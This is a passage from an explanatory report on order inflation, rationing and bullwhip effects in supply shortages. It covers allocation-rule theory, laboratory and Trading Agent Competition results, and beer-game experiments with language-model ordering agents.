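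In this example, the linear rule performs better even when buyers exploit it. If only the largest buyer inflates its order, to 85, the total loss is 450. If all three inflate their orders by 15 units, each buyer's deduction also rises by 15, and the division returns to 20, 40 and 60. The goods then go where they are worth most, although the supplier can no longer infer true demand from its order book. This division wouldn't hold if some buyers inflated their orders much more than others.

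*Capacity Choice and Allocation* also covers how much capacity the supplier chooses to build. A rule that buyers can manipulate may lead the supplier to build more than it would under a truthful one. Switching to a truthful rule can therefore lower profits for the supplier, the supply chain and even the retailers. But under a manipulable rule, whatever capacity the supplier chooses will look far too small compared with the orders it receives.

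### Past sales and fixed priority

Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers divide scarce goods according to past sales rather than current orders, as General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard did at the time. A buyer then gains nothing by inflating its order, but it can still try to improve its sales record.

In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Cachon and Lariviere analyse turn-and-earn, the version that most car makers use, in which a dealer earns the right to another car by selling one. Their model has two retailers in separate markets and two periods. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. The supplier then reserves second-period capacity equal to the difference in first-period sales for the retailer that sold more, and divides the rest equally. If capacity is 120 and the retailers sold 55 and 45 units, the leader can claim 65 and the other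 55.

Each retailer therefore sells more in the slack period than it otherwise would, hoping for a larger share later. In equilibrium both do so equally, so neither gains an advantage. The supplier's profit rises because less of its capacity stands idle, while the retailers' profits fall. The supply chain as a whole tends to gain when capacity is mildly tight and lose when it is very tight. The rule has no effect if capacity is large enough to cover high demand, or so small that retailers can't sell extra even in the slack period.

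For buyer agents, this moves the problem to before the shortage. An agent that expects a shortage next year and knows that its supplier looks at purchase history has a reason to overbuy now. Its orders would look like ordinary growth to the supplier, which would not have a current shortage as a warning sign.

A fixed order of priority also makes false orders pointless. The supplier fills one customer's order completely before turning to the next, so a customer that asks for too much receives goods it doesn't want. But some customers do want extra goods, as Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) found in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*. They studied daily records of 3,251 store-product combinations from 73 Chinese supermarkets supplied by one warehouse, which filled orders in the sequence they arrived. When the warehouse's stock of a product fell into the lowest tenth of its usual range,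 the chance that a store would order it on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent.

Bray and colleagues call this an inventory run, by analogy with a bank run. The stores ordered more than they currently needed to guard against later shortages, but they did want the goods. In the paper's stylised model, stores order only what they need until the warehouse's stock falls to a threshold, and then they all build up private reserves at once. If each of 73 stores wanted two extra units, they would immediately use up a stock of 146. The real runs were milder. The researchers estimated how the supply chain would have behaved without the runs, and concluded that they added between 6 and 19 per cent to the study's measures of the bullwhip effect.

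Each morning a program recommended how much of every product the stores should order, and staff changed about 10 per cent of the recommendations by hand. The program didn't use the warehouse's stock level, but staff could see it, so the runs probably came from their changes. A buyer agent that could also see the stock level could react to it for every product, every day.

This complicates the advice to share more information. Lee and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer show its customers its production and stock, so that they don't inflate their orders over an imaginary shortage. They acknowledge that this won't determine who gets the goods in a real shortage. In the supermarkets, staff seem to have used their view of the warehouse's falling stock to decide when to start hoarding.

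### Longer waits and larger swings

Shortages also lengthen lead times, and the pump factory's reorder point has already shown how a longer wait can produce a surge of orders. Forecasting makes it worse. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how much forecasting and lead times add to the variation in orders. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on the same work, they give a formula for a retailer that forecasts demand as the average of its last *p* periods, waits *L* periods for delivery, and orders enough each period to bring its stock up to a target. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, then

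variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

This happens because the retailer reacts twice to each unexpected change in demand. Suppose demand is normally 100 units a week and rises to 120 for one week. The retailer replaces the 120 units it sold. If it forecasts from a four-week average, its forecast also rises by 5 units a week, and because its target stock must cover the whole lead time of *L* weeks, the target rises by 5*L*. It therefore orders 130 units if the lead time is two weeks and 150 if it is six. When the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls again, and the retailer orders 90 or 70 units instead of 100.

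With a four-period average, the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times that of demand when the lead time is two periods, and at least 8.5 times when it is six. This bound is exact if the retailer holds no safety stock, and Chen and colleagues report that it was also close in simulations with safety stock. They assume that a retailer can return surplus goods for free when its target falls sharply, which is unrealistic, but their simulations suggest that this makes little difference.

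No buyer in this model tries to game the supplier, and supply never runs out. In a real shortage, inflated orders and longer waits could each increase the other. If the supplier in the spiral example kept all 5,300 ordered units on its books and made 120 a week, it would quote a wait of about 44 weeks. Buyers' programs would then raise their target stocks to cover that wait, even though most of the queue would be orders nobody needs.

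### Which assumptions automation changes

The spiral requires buyers to revise their orders, and software makes that much faster. Ten rounds of weekly ordering take ten weeks, during which a planner may notice that something is wrong. NEC's agent takes about 80 seconds to adjust a delivery, so ten rounds at that pace would take less than 15 minutes. But a round can go only as fast as the slower side. The supermarket warehouse checked its stores' orders once a day, so buyers waiting for its response could complete only one round a day. A seller agent that answers immediately would remove this delay, which is a reason to expect more trouble when both sides are automated than when only one is.

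Ordering more often needn't worsen the forecasting problem, because *L* and *p* both count ordering periods. When a company switches from weekly to daily orders, its six-week lead time goes from 6 periods to 42. If it also extends its four-week average from 4 periods to 28, the bound stays at 8.5. If the program still averages the last four observations, which now cover only four days, the bound rises to 242.5.

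Automation also makes surplus orders cheaper to place and cancel. In the simplified rationing game, halving the cost of a surplus unit doubles the equilibrium order. But software reduces only the clerical part of that cost. Surplus orders remain expensive if the contract requires the buyer to put down a deposit or to accept and pay for the goods.

Phantom orders alone can make supply look short. Suppose two suppliers have 80 units each, and three buyers need 50 each. The total supply of 160 is enough. If each buyer splits its order evenly, each supplier receives orders for 75 and fills them. If each buyer instead sends its full order to both suppliers and plans to cancel the surplus, each supplier sees orders for 150 against a stock of 80 and starts rationing. A buyer that learns of the rationing has a reason to inflate its next order.

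The least certain change is in how similar the buyers are. In the spiral, all three respond in the same way. Suppose instead that one always orders 50 units, while the other two keep raising their orders until they receive the 50 they need. Their orders then settle at 125 each, and the spiral stops. The steady buyer receives 20 units, half of what it would get if all three ordered the same amount. More generally, orders settle as long as the buyers who keep adjusting need less in total than the supplier has.

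If many companies license the same procurement software, fewer of them are likely to keep their orders steady while the others inflate theirs. The vendor could program every copy to order only what its user needs. In the example with equal needs, each buyer would still receive 40 units, and none would place surplus orders. But each company would then gain by switching to a program that inflates its orders.

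## Experiments with people and with earlier trading programs

In the examples so far, buyers inflate their orders as far as the incentives allow. To see whether real decision-makers do the same, researchers have paid people to play the rationing game. A series of programming competitions has also put software in a similar position. The laboratory experiments have clear rules, but the stakes are small and the subjects are people rather than programs. In the competitions, programs made every trade, but the market was invented and programmers could rewrite their programs between rounds.

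### People inflate less than the theory predicts

Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, paid subjects to act as retailers. Two retailers shared one supplier, which divided its capacity in proportion to their orders when it could not fill them all. The subjects ordered beyond their needs by substantially less than Nash equilibrium predicted.

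Their explanation is that people optimise imperfectly. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they allow for the same imprecision in others. In the usual version, a player places order *x* with probability

*P*(*x*) = *e*^(*π*(*x*)/*β*) / Σ *e*^(*π*(*y*)/*β*),

where *π*(*x*) is the expected payoff from ordering *x*, the sum runs over all possible orders *y*, and *β* measures how imprecise the player is. If *β* is close to zero, the player almost always picks the best order.

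If two buyers need 50 units each, the supplier has 80, surplus orders cost nothing, and nobody may order more than 200, then in the Nash equilibrium both order 200 and receive 40. But when one orders 200, the other loses only about one unit by ordering 190 instead of 200. With *β* equal to 2 units, a buyer choosing between those two orders picks 200 only about 63 per cent of the time, although it would almost never pick 50 over 200. Because orders can't exceed 200, mistakes can only make them smaller, so the average order falls. Smaller orders from one buyer also give the other less reason to inflate its own, since against a rival that orders 100, an order of 167 is enough to receive the full 50.

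This model fitted the subjects' orders better than several other behavioural theories. Chen, Su and Zhao also found that subjects became more rational as they repeated the game, but might never reach the equilibrium.

People can also order less truthfully than Nash theory predicts. Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found this in an experiment where retailers didn't know their own demand in advance. So a supplier that adopts an allocation rule under which honest orders are the most profitable may still receive distorted ones from human buyers.

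### Reasoning further ahead

Another explanation is based on how many steps of reasoning each player uses. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and a level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0. Players at each higher level assume the others are a mix of the levels below their own. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* (Cui and Zhang, 2018) applies this idea to retailers under proportional allocation.

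In the example of three buyers who need 50 units each and share 120, a level-0 buyer orders 50. A level-1 buyer expects the other two to order 50 each, so it orders 71 to receive the 50 it needs. A level-2 buyer that expects one level-0 rival and one level-1 rival orders about 87. If each level instead expected all its rivals to be exactly one level below it, the orders would be 50, 71, 102 and 146, the same series that the spiral produced over successive rounds. A buyer can therefore work through the whole spiral before it places its first order.

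The model predicts larger orders when the supplier has less capacity, when there are fewer retailers and when the retailers reason further ahead. Having fewer retailers raises orders even if supply per retailer stays the same. The level-1 order is 71 units when three retailers share 120 units, and 83 when two share 80. With fewer rivals, a retailer's own large order does more to lower the fraction that everyone receives, so the retailer has to inflate its order more to get its 50 units.

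Cui and Zhang also predict that a retailer's profit first rises and then falls as the retailer reasons through more steps. If both rivals order 71 units, a buyer that orders 102 receives exactly the 50 it needs. A buyer that reasons two steps too far orders 208 and receives 71, which is 21 more than it needs. An experiment with paid participants confirmed the predictions.

If limited reasoning restrains people's orders, software that reasons further may inflate its orders more. This is an inference, because these experiments measured only people's reasoning, but two findings support it. Orders rose with the retailers' sophistication, and people moved towards the equilibrium with practice. A buyer agent could practise on thousands of simulated shortages before it met a real one.

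The link between reasoning and profit suggests the opposite, because a company that tunes its agent on results should stop at the depth of reasoning that works best against its rivals. But if the rivals tune their agents too, each company gains by having its agent reason slightly more deeply than the rest, and the best depth keeps rising. Even agents that don't reason about their rivals can cause a spiral, as happened with the rule based on the last delivery.

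### Building capacity for inflated orders

Inflated orders also mislead the people who set a supplier's production capacity. In *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays*, Goncalves and Arango (2010) had 80 engineering students at the National University of Colombia play the supplier while a computer played the retailers. They excluded five students whose decisions were extreme, such as adding 500 times the initial capacity.

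Each student started with orders and capacity of 100 units a week and a ten-week backlog. Early in the game, real demand rose permanently by 20 units a week. The instructions included this figure and a warning that customers might inflate their orders if waits grew longer. The students could then change their capacity every week until week 40, and they earned more for keeping down the combined cost of capacity, backlog and changes in capacity.

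The computer set the retailers' weekly orders at

*d* + (*αdB*/*K* − *B*)/*τ*,

or at zero if this was negative. Here *d* is real demand, *B* is the backlog and *K* is capacity, so *B*/*K* is the current wait in weeks. The retailers corrected their orders over *τ* weeks. They planned for a wait *α* times as long as the current one, with *α* set at 1.1 or 1.5.

If the supplier matches its capacity to real demand, so that *K* = *d*, the backlog grows by (*α* − 1)*B*/*τ* each week. With *τ* at four weeks, the value Goncalves and Arango use in their estimates, that is 2.5 per cent a week when *α* is 1.1 and 12.5 per cent when it is 1.5. To shorten the wait, the supplier therefore has to build more capacity than real demand requires. The best policy is to invest heavily at the start and then taper the investment to nothing.

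The students invested too much for too long, then cut back too little. In the table, each result is a multiple of the optimal value. The medians come from the individual costs that Goncalves and Arango list.

| Order inflation (*α*) | Delay before capacity changes | Final capacity | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 week | 1.7 | 7 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 3 weeks | 1.7 | 8 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 1 week | 2.8 | 13 | 914 |
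| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 4.4 | 19 | 197 |

The mean costs exaggerate how badly a typical student did. Costs rose with the square of the backlog, so a few very large backlogs dominate the averages. With strong inflation and a one-week delay, six of the 19 students ended with costs above $4 million, against an optimum of about $5,000, while the best student's costs were only 48 per cent above the optimum. All the students had the same information and faced the same retailers, so small differences in their early decisions probably had a large effect on their costs.

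The students did badly even when they knew the true demand, which counts against the common advice that suppliers should look at final sales rather than orders. A seller agent with a simple planning rule could do badly too. Goncalves and Arango simulated a supplier that builds enough capacity to clear its backlog within a target time. When real demand rose by 10 per cent, the backlog rose by about 200 per cent and capacity by about 400 per cent. Neither the simulation nor the experiment is evidence that buyers will inflate their orders, because the researchers built that behaviour into the retailers.

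### The first-day rush in the Trading Agent Competition

The Trading Agent Competition used programs as buyers instead of people. In its supply chain game, first held in 2003, six agents at a time ran competing personal computer makers. Each bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembled up to 16 models and sold them to customers over 220 simulated days. An agent had 15 seconds to make all of a day's decisions. Teams couldn't change their programs during a day's games, according to UT Austin's *About the TAC SCM competition*. The suppliers and customers followed fixed rules, so no person approved a deal on either side.

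A flaw in the suppliers' pricing set off a rush on the first day. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, describe it from the inside, since they built the University of Michigan's agent, Deep Maize. A supplier charged

base price × (1 − ½ × share of its capacity still free).

At the start all the capacity was free, so parts cost half their base price. Customers' maximum prices for a computer ranged from 75 to 125 per cent of the combined base prices of its parts, so buying at half price was very likely to be profitable. Every purchase also used up capacity and raised the price for the next buyer, so an agent that expected its rivals to buy early had even more reason to buy early too.

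UT Austin's agent, TacTex, asked each supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game, and it led that round. By the second seeding round, which set the pairings for the semifinals, every agent that finished ahead of Deep Maize was also buying aggressively on the first day. The tactic spread at least partly because people studied the game and revised their code between rounds. Its spread is better evidence of how companies might adjust their agents under competition than of what the agents would learn on their own.

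The rush resembled panic buying, but the main harm came from oversupply. Agents agreed to buy most of a year's parts before they knew how many computers customers would want. If demand was low, they all had too many parts and cut their prices below cost. Some agents also had to wait until well into the year for a key component because their rivals had reserved the early deliveries.

### Deep Maize's request for 85,000 parts

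The Michigan team decided to block the rush. Deep Maize asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each component that supplier made, or 170 days of production, to arrive by day 30. The supplier could offer only a partial delivery on day 30 or the full quantity much later, and it reserved the capacity for both while it waited for an answer. Rivals whose requests came next in the queue received no useful offers that day. Deep Maize then accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units, and turned down the full quantity.

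This was effectively a phantom order, placed to keep other buyers out. The game's designers had foreseen the tactic and added a reputation penalty: suppliers gave lower priority to agents that refused their offers. The Michigan team went ahead because most rivals did their important buying on the first day, so losing priority later might not matter much. A reputation penalty could be similarly weak at the start of a real shortage if buyers expect the first rush of orders to determine who gets the goods.

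Deep Maize first used its tactic of blocking the first-day rush for components in the second round of semifinals. Just after the midpoint of the first game, someone wrote "why we can't get hard disks?" in the tournament's chatroom and asked for the administrator. In Deep Maize's group, first-day orders averaged about 27,400 units for each component from each supplier, and agents made an average profit of $7.02 million. In the other group, where nobody blocked the rush, orders averaged about 70,700 units and agents lost an average of $17.51 million.

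The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different agents and faced different demand. Across all the semifinal and final games, the average result was a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. After adjusting for demand, Estelle and colleagues put the figures at a profit of $5.20 million and a loss of $1.41 million. Blocking helped when demand was low but did harm in the games with the highest demand, which were the closest to a shortage. Its overall success is therefore weak evidence that it would help in a shortage.

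The team then ran controlled simulations with versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how they bought on the first day. Each additional aggressive buyer reduced the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average. Yet in the only equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one strategy, four of the six bought aggressively. When agents could randomise, each bought aggressively with probability 0.82 and had an expected loss of $9.59 million. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005) calls this outcome "self destructive". With one agent blocking, the expected profit was between $5.92 million and $7.01 million.

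Blocking was also worthwhile for individual agents. When every agent could choose between normal buying, aggressive buying and blocking, in one equilibrium each agent blocked with probability 0.58. Huge false requests could therefore become routine among agents that only maximise profit, at least under these rules.

### Changing the rules

For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing, divided the customer market into segments and charged agents for storage. First-day buying stayed high in the qualifying round, so they raised the storage charge fivefold, but that didn't work either. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, by Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, found that in games without blocking, agents ordered 14 per cent more on the first day than in 2003.

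Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical mechanism design*, tested whether any storage charge would have been high enough to prevent the first-day rush for supplies, using 2,670 games simulated over six months. At an annual charge of 100 per cent, about the tournament's average, the most stable outcomes had agents committing between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game on the first day. Higher charges reduced the rush at first, but had little further effect above 200 per cent. At 320 per cent, agents still committed about a third of capacity, and they almost always lost money. The paper concluded that no reasonable charge was likely to have achieved what the organisers wanted.

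The new pricing had made Deep Maize's original trick unattractive, but FreeAgent won the 2004 final with a narrower version. Like most of its rivals, it bought processors early. It also blocked rivals' requests for the other parts, which it bought later at high prices. FreeAgent paid 88 per cent of the base price for those parts on average, while the third-placed agent paid 61 per cent. But processors made up about half the cost of a computer's parts, and FreeAgent also sold its computers at good prices. It averaged a profit of $10.28 million.

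Some rivals coped by placing large orders again the next day. Others were left with parts that they couldn't combine into computers. SouthamptonSCM finished last, with an average loss of $10.41 million and about 13,700 processors and 43,900 other parts unsold. Deep Maize, whose team had introduced blocking a year earlier, lost $5.12 million. Almost 40 per cent of customer demand went unmet, partly because the agents needed time to build up stock. Both the unsold parts and the unmet demand would be easy to miss in a count of total parts delivered.

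After 2004, a more thorough redesign dealt with the reservations themselves. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) reports that suppliers began holding back about half of their future capacity for later business. Suppliers also tracked how often each agent placed an order after receiving an offer, and agents that refused too many offers faced higher prices and worse availability. Orders required a 10 per cent down payment.

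Collins and colleagues say that these games, played over several years by agents from 75 teams, suggest that nobody can now subvert the competition through such manipulation. Collins led the redesign, so he is partly judging his own work, and the changes were made together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The reasoning is still convincing. One huge request can no longer tie up a supplier's whole output, and an agent has more to lose from the reputation penalty because it now applies while much of the capacity is still to be sold. Agents could still mislead one another about prices, for example by making a few offers to customers far below the market price to feed a false signal into their rivals' pricing models.

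Even after the redesign, three of the six agents in the 2005 finals lost money on average, according to UT Austin's *Scores for TAC 2005 Finals*. TacTex-05 won with an average of $4.7 million, down from $14.9 million in the seeding round. Results depended heavily on which six agents were playing, so a company that tests its buyer agent against one set of rivals could misjudge how the agent would do against another.

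The suppliers in all these games followed a published formula and never bargained. In the Supply Chain Management League, a later competition, agents run factories and negotiate with one another over purchases and sales, which comes closer to automation on both sides. An agent can promise goods that depend on a delivery from its own supplier, and may then breach its contract if that delivery fails.

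## Experiments with language-model agents that place orders

The programs in the Trading Agent Competition followed strategies that their programmers had written and revised. A language model has no built-in ordering strategy, so a company describes its stock in plain words and asks the model how much to order. Researchers have tested such agents in the beer game, a supply-chain exercise, and one group has used them to simulate drug shortages. These experiments show how agents order when deliveries are slow and information is poor. They are weaker evidence of how buyers compete, because no supplier in them has to choose between buyers.

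### The beer game

Jay Forrester developed the game in the 1950s to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric, as Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues recount in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides only how much beer to order from the next firm up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk, so orders are the only information that travels up the chain. Each firm pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes its customer.

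In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two weeks to arrive. The retailer therefore receives only 4 cases a week for three weeks after demand rises, and its stock falls by 12. If it knew the change was permanent, it could order 20 cases at once (8 for the new weekly demand and 12 to refill its shelves) and then order 8 a week. But the wholesaler would see orders jump from 4 cases to 20 and could not tell that most of the increase was a one-off.

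Nobody in the chain has a rival, and the factory eventually gets everything it orders, so supply is late but never really short.

### What the agents cost, and how they compare with students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, a team from Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech replaced all four players with language-model agents. Each week, a prompt gives the agent its stock, its backlog, the order that has just come in, its own last order and the last delivery. The agent replies with a single number. In the default set-up, the four agents use the same model, share no information and have no limit on their orders. The team ran each set-up 30 times with identical prompts and identical customer demand.

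The team compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams. The paper describes the agents as exceeding human experts, but according to Long and colleagues the students were business school undergraduates, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would do against professional planners.

The table gives the total cost of the whole chain. The spread is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that version of the game.

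| Players | Average, 20 weeks | Average, 25 weeks | Spread, 25 weeks | Worst run, 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3,207 | 6,239 | 90% | 14,755 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | – | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 728 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | – | – | – |
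| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | – | – | – |

GPT-5 mini's average cost in the 20-week game was a third lower than the students'. But seven of the 11 student teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average, and the median team spent 1,735. Four teams with costs between about 4,700 and 8,800 pulled the students' average up. The researchers excluded another result, 208,920, as an anomaly. Including it would raise the students' average to about 20,000.

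The 25-week game had fewer teams but similar results. The agents' advantage over these students came mainly from avoiding very high costs. The six student teams had a median cost of about 3,500, again below GPT-5 mini's average, but two of them spent more than 11,000, and a seventh team, which the researchers excluded, spent almost 80,000. GPT-5 mini's worst run in 30 cost 8,644.

Long and colleagues name the choice of model as the most important influence on cost, and the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini supports this. They noticed that the newer reasoning models often used an order-up-to rule, which raises stock to a target level each week, while older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 couldn't do the job because they failed to give their order in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

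In the rest of the table, though, general ability is a poor predictor of cost. Qwen2.5 3B is a very small model, yet its chain cost about a third as much as GPT-5 mini's, possibly because a simple agent passes orders up the chain with little change. That works well when demand rises once and then stays constant, but it might hurt a company whose supplier was running out.

The published figures for this experiment don't all agree, partly because the team ran games of two lengths. The paper's text gives a spread between runs of 13 to 46 per cent, which matches the 20-week results, but the spread reaches 52 per cent over 25 weeks. The largest saving over students is 67 per cent in the abstract and 80 per cent in the conclusion, where the higher figure matches Qwen2.5 3B with extra information and a budget limit. The text puts the older models' costs an order of magnitude above the students',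 and Long and colleagues wrote of costs up to five times as high, but the paper's latest tables show two to four times. The paper gives the students' 25-week average as 6,739, although the six results it lists average 6,239.

The game's length also affects how bad the results look. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged about 107 a week over the first 20 weeks and, if the longer runs used the same settings, about 357 a week over the last five. Costs also rose steeply for human players, at least doubling between week 20 and week 25 for five of the seven student teams with both figures. A short trial could therefore make an ordering agent look much cheaper and safer than it would be in a shortage that lasts for months.

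### Variation that comes from the agents themselves

The ordinary bullwhip effect appears within a single run, whereas the agent bullwhip is a difference between runs with the same customer demand. For a given week, one can measure how much a firm's order varies from run to run, and compare that with the variation in the orders it receives from its customer:

ratio = variance across runs of the firm's order / variance across runs of its customer's order.

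An agent bullwhip occurs when this ratio is above 1. For example, if the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of four runs, the variance is 0.5. If the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12, the variance is 8 and the ratio is 16. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* also applies the term when a single firm's orders vary more across runs in one week than in the week before.

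The team showed both patterns with 30 runs of Qwen-3 4B. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs. The differences were larger at the wholesaler and largest at the distributor and the factory, and they grew as the game went on. A small difference in an early order changes the stock, the backlog and the goods in transit, so the agents face different situations in later weeks and order differently.

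In a real supply chain, demand would also differ from one run to the next. The paper therefore splits the total variance of a firm's orders in two:

total variance = variance of the average order across demand paths + average variance of orders within one demand path.

The demand-driven part comes from customers. The decision-driven part would remain even if everyone knew in advance exactly what customers would buy. To isolate it, the researchers kept customer demand at 4 cases every week. The agents had no changes in demand to react to, yet their orders still differed between runs, and the differences again became larger further up the supply chain and over time.

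A simplified model in the paper explains why small errors matter so much. Each firm forecasts its customer's orders by moving its old forecast a fraction *λ* of the way towards the latest order. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to *θ* times the forecast, plus a random error. Each firm multiplies the variance that it receives from below by at least

Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*).

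If every firm's error has variance *σ*², the decision-driven variance of orders at the *k*th firm is at least

2*σ*²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k* − 1)).

The 2 is there because each error affects two orders. If the agent sets its target one case too high this week, it orders one case too many, and next week it orders one too few to correct the mistake.

With *θ* = 3, *λ* = 0.2 and errors of variance 1, Γ is 2.6. The decision-driven variance is then at least 2 at the retailer, 7 at the wholesaler, 21 at the distributor and 56 at the factory. Slower forecasts, a common remedy for the ordinary bullwhip effect, help much less against this variance. If *λ* falls to 0.02, customer demand with a variance of 1 adds only about 1.6 to the variance of the factory's orders, but the agents' errors still add at least 9.6.

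The model assumes that errors are independent and that firms can place negative orders, which amounts to returning goods, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't predictions. Qwen-3 4B is also a small language model, and stronger ones have appeared since the experiments. However, GPT-5 mini's costs varied widely too, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models. Random variation between answers doesn't fully explain the problem either, since taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order didn't stabilize the supply chain.

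A supplier in a shortage can therefore receive false signals of demand even when no buyer is acting strategically. An order may surge because customers want more, because the buyer is inflating it, or because the buyer's agent happened to produce a high number, and the supplier cannot tell which from the order alone.

### Goods on the way

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, a study of the beer game with agents of mixed ability, identifies a more systematic mistake. In its version of the game, customers buy between 0 and 8 cases a week at random, and each agent tries to minimise its own firm's costs rather than the chain's. Researchers from Harbin and Hong Kong ran every set-up 32 times over 20 weeks, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as the weaker agents and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the stronger ones.

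The researchers estimated how the agents' orders responded to stock on the shelf and to goods ordered but not yet delivered. A case on its way should reduce the next order by as much as a case on the shelf, because both will be available to sell. The agents gave too little weight to goods on the way in every set-up and for both model families, a mistake people also make in this game.

In the standard game, the retailer needs 12 extra cases after demand rises. If it orders them in week 5 and then forgets the order, its shelves still look empty in weeks 6 and 7, so it orders the same 12 cases twice more. By the time the first delivery arrives, it has ordered 36 extra cases instead of 12. If a shortage stretched the wait from three weeks to twelve, it would order the same cases twelve times. The study's test shows the direction of the agents' error but not its size, so real agents may repeat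 far less of each order. But the error leads to more surplus orders when deliveries slow down, as they do in a shortage.

The researchers also tested a fixed formula that averages recent demand and subtracts goods on the way. They found no significant bullwhip effect and no sign that it neglected the supply line. They count this against the formula because they want to simulate human behaviour, but it would be an advantage for a company that only wants to reorder chips, at least when demand is this stable.

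### One strong agent among weaker ones

When every firm in the chain used a stronger model, the total cost fell from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek models and from 642 to 567 with GPT models. Real companies won't all upgrade at the same time, so the researchers also put a strong agent in each of the four positions in turn, with weak agents in the other three.

The strong agent helped moderately when it was placed at the retailer. It made orders more variable than they were with four weak agents when it was placed at the wholesaler, distributor or factory. It lowered its own firm's costs but raised the total cost of the chain.

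The study's explanation is that a strong agent further up the supply chain still sees only the distorted orders that reach it, and reacts to them more forcefully. This fits the better result at the retailer, which sees real demand. But the researchers didn't vary the strength of the agents' reactions separately, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The incentive problem exists whatever the cause, because a distributor that upgrades its agent would see its own costs fall and have no reason to notice the damage elsewhere.

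DeepSeek agents usually ordered more steadily than GPT agents, with significantly lower variance in nine of 12 comparisons. When all four agents were strong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two families, and they suggest that capable models arrive at much the same near-optimal strategy. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the families behave alike. If strong agents from different vendors did behave alike, a spiral of inflated orders would be harder to stop, as it would be if all the buyers used the same software.

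### Sharing stock levels

*Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a short conference version of the same study, emphasises the benefits of shared information. In half the set-ups, every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four firms. When all the agents were strong, sharing lowered the total cost from 487 to 407 for DeepSeek and from 567 to 412 for GPT. With sharing, upgrading a single agent no longer raised the cost of the whole chain.

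Some of this improvement may come from the instructions, because the prompt for the sharing condition also asked agents to make "globally optimal decisions", while the other prompt told them to rely solely on their own local state. A test that changed only the information would show how much it contributed. The Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech team shared selected data through a central agent and found that information on stock and goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse.

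Jiang and colleagues compare full information sharing with none, but companies in a shortage would probably share only some information. A supplier might show its stock to its direct customers but not to their customers, or show only a delivery date. Sharing is also safer in this game than in a real market, because a wholesaler that sees the distributor's stock falling has no competitor who might buy it first. The wholesaler therefore has less reason to hoard than the supermarkets that Bray and colleagues studied.

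### Do the two studies of the beer game disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict between the steady agents in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* and the unreliable ones in *Reliability and Effectiveness* comes from averages. The table shows the variance of orders without information sharing, alongside results for two groups of human players from an earlier replication study.

| Players | Mean variance | Median variance |
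|---|---|---|
| Weaker DeepSeek agents | 39 | 19 |
| Weaker GPT agents | 58 | 23 |
| Stronger DeepSeek agents | 29 | 12 |
| Stronger GPT agents | 31 | 14 |
| People, first group | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, second group | 1,148 | 31 |

Measured by the mean, people's orders varied about 20 to 290 times as much as the agents'. Measured by the median, the weaker agents' orders varied about as much as those of the first group of people, and the stronger agents' orders varied somewhat less. Nearly all of the gap in the means comes from a few people who placed enormous orders. In the Georgia Tech results, too, the agents avoided the worst human failures but didn't clearly beat a typical student team.

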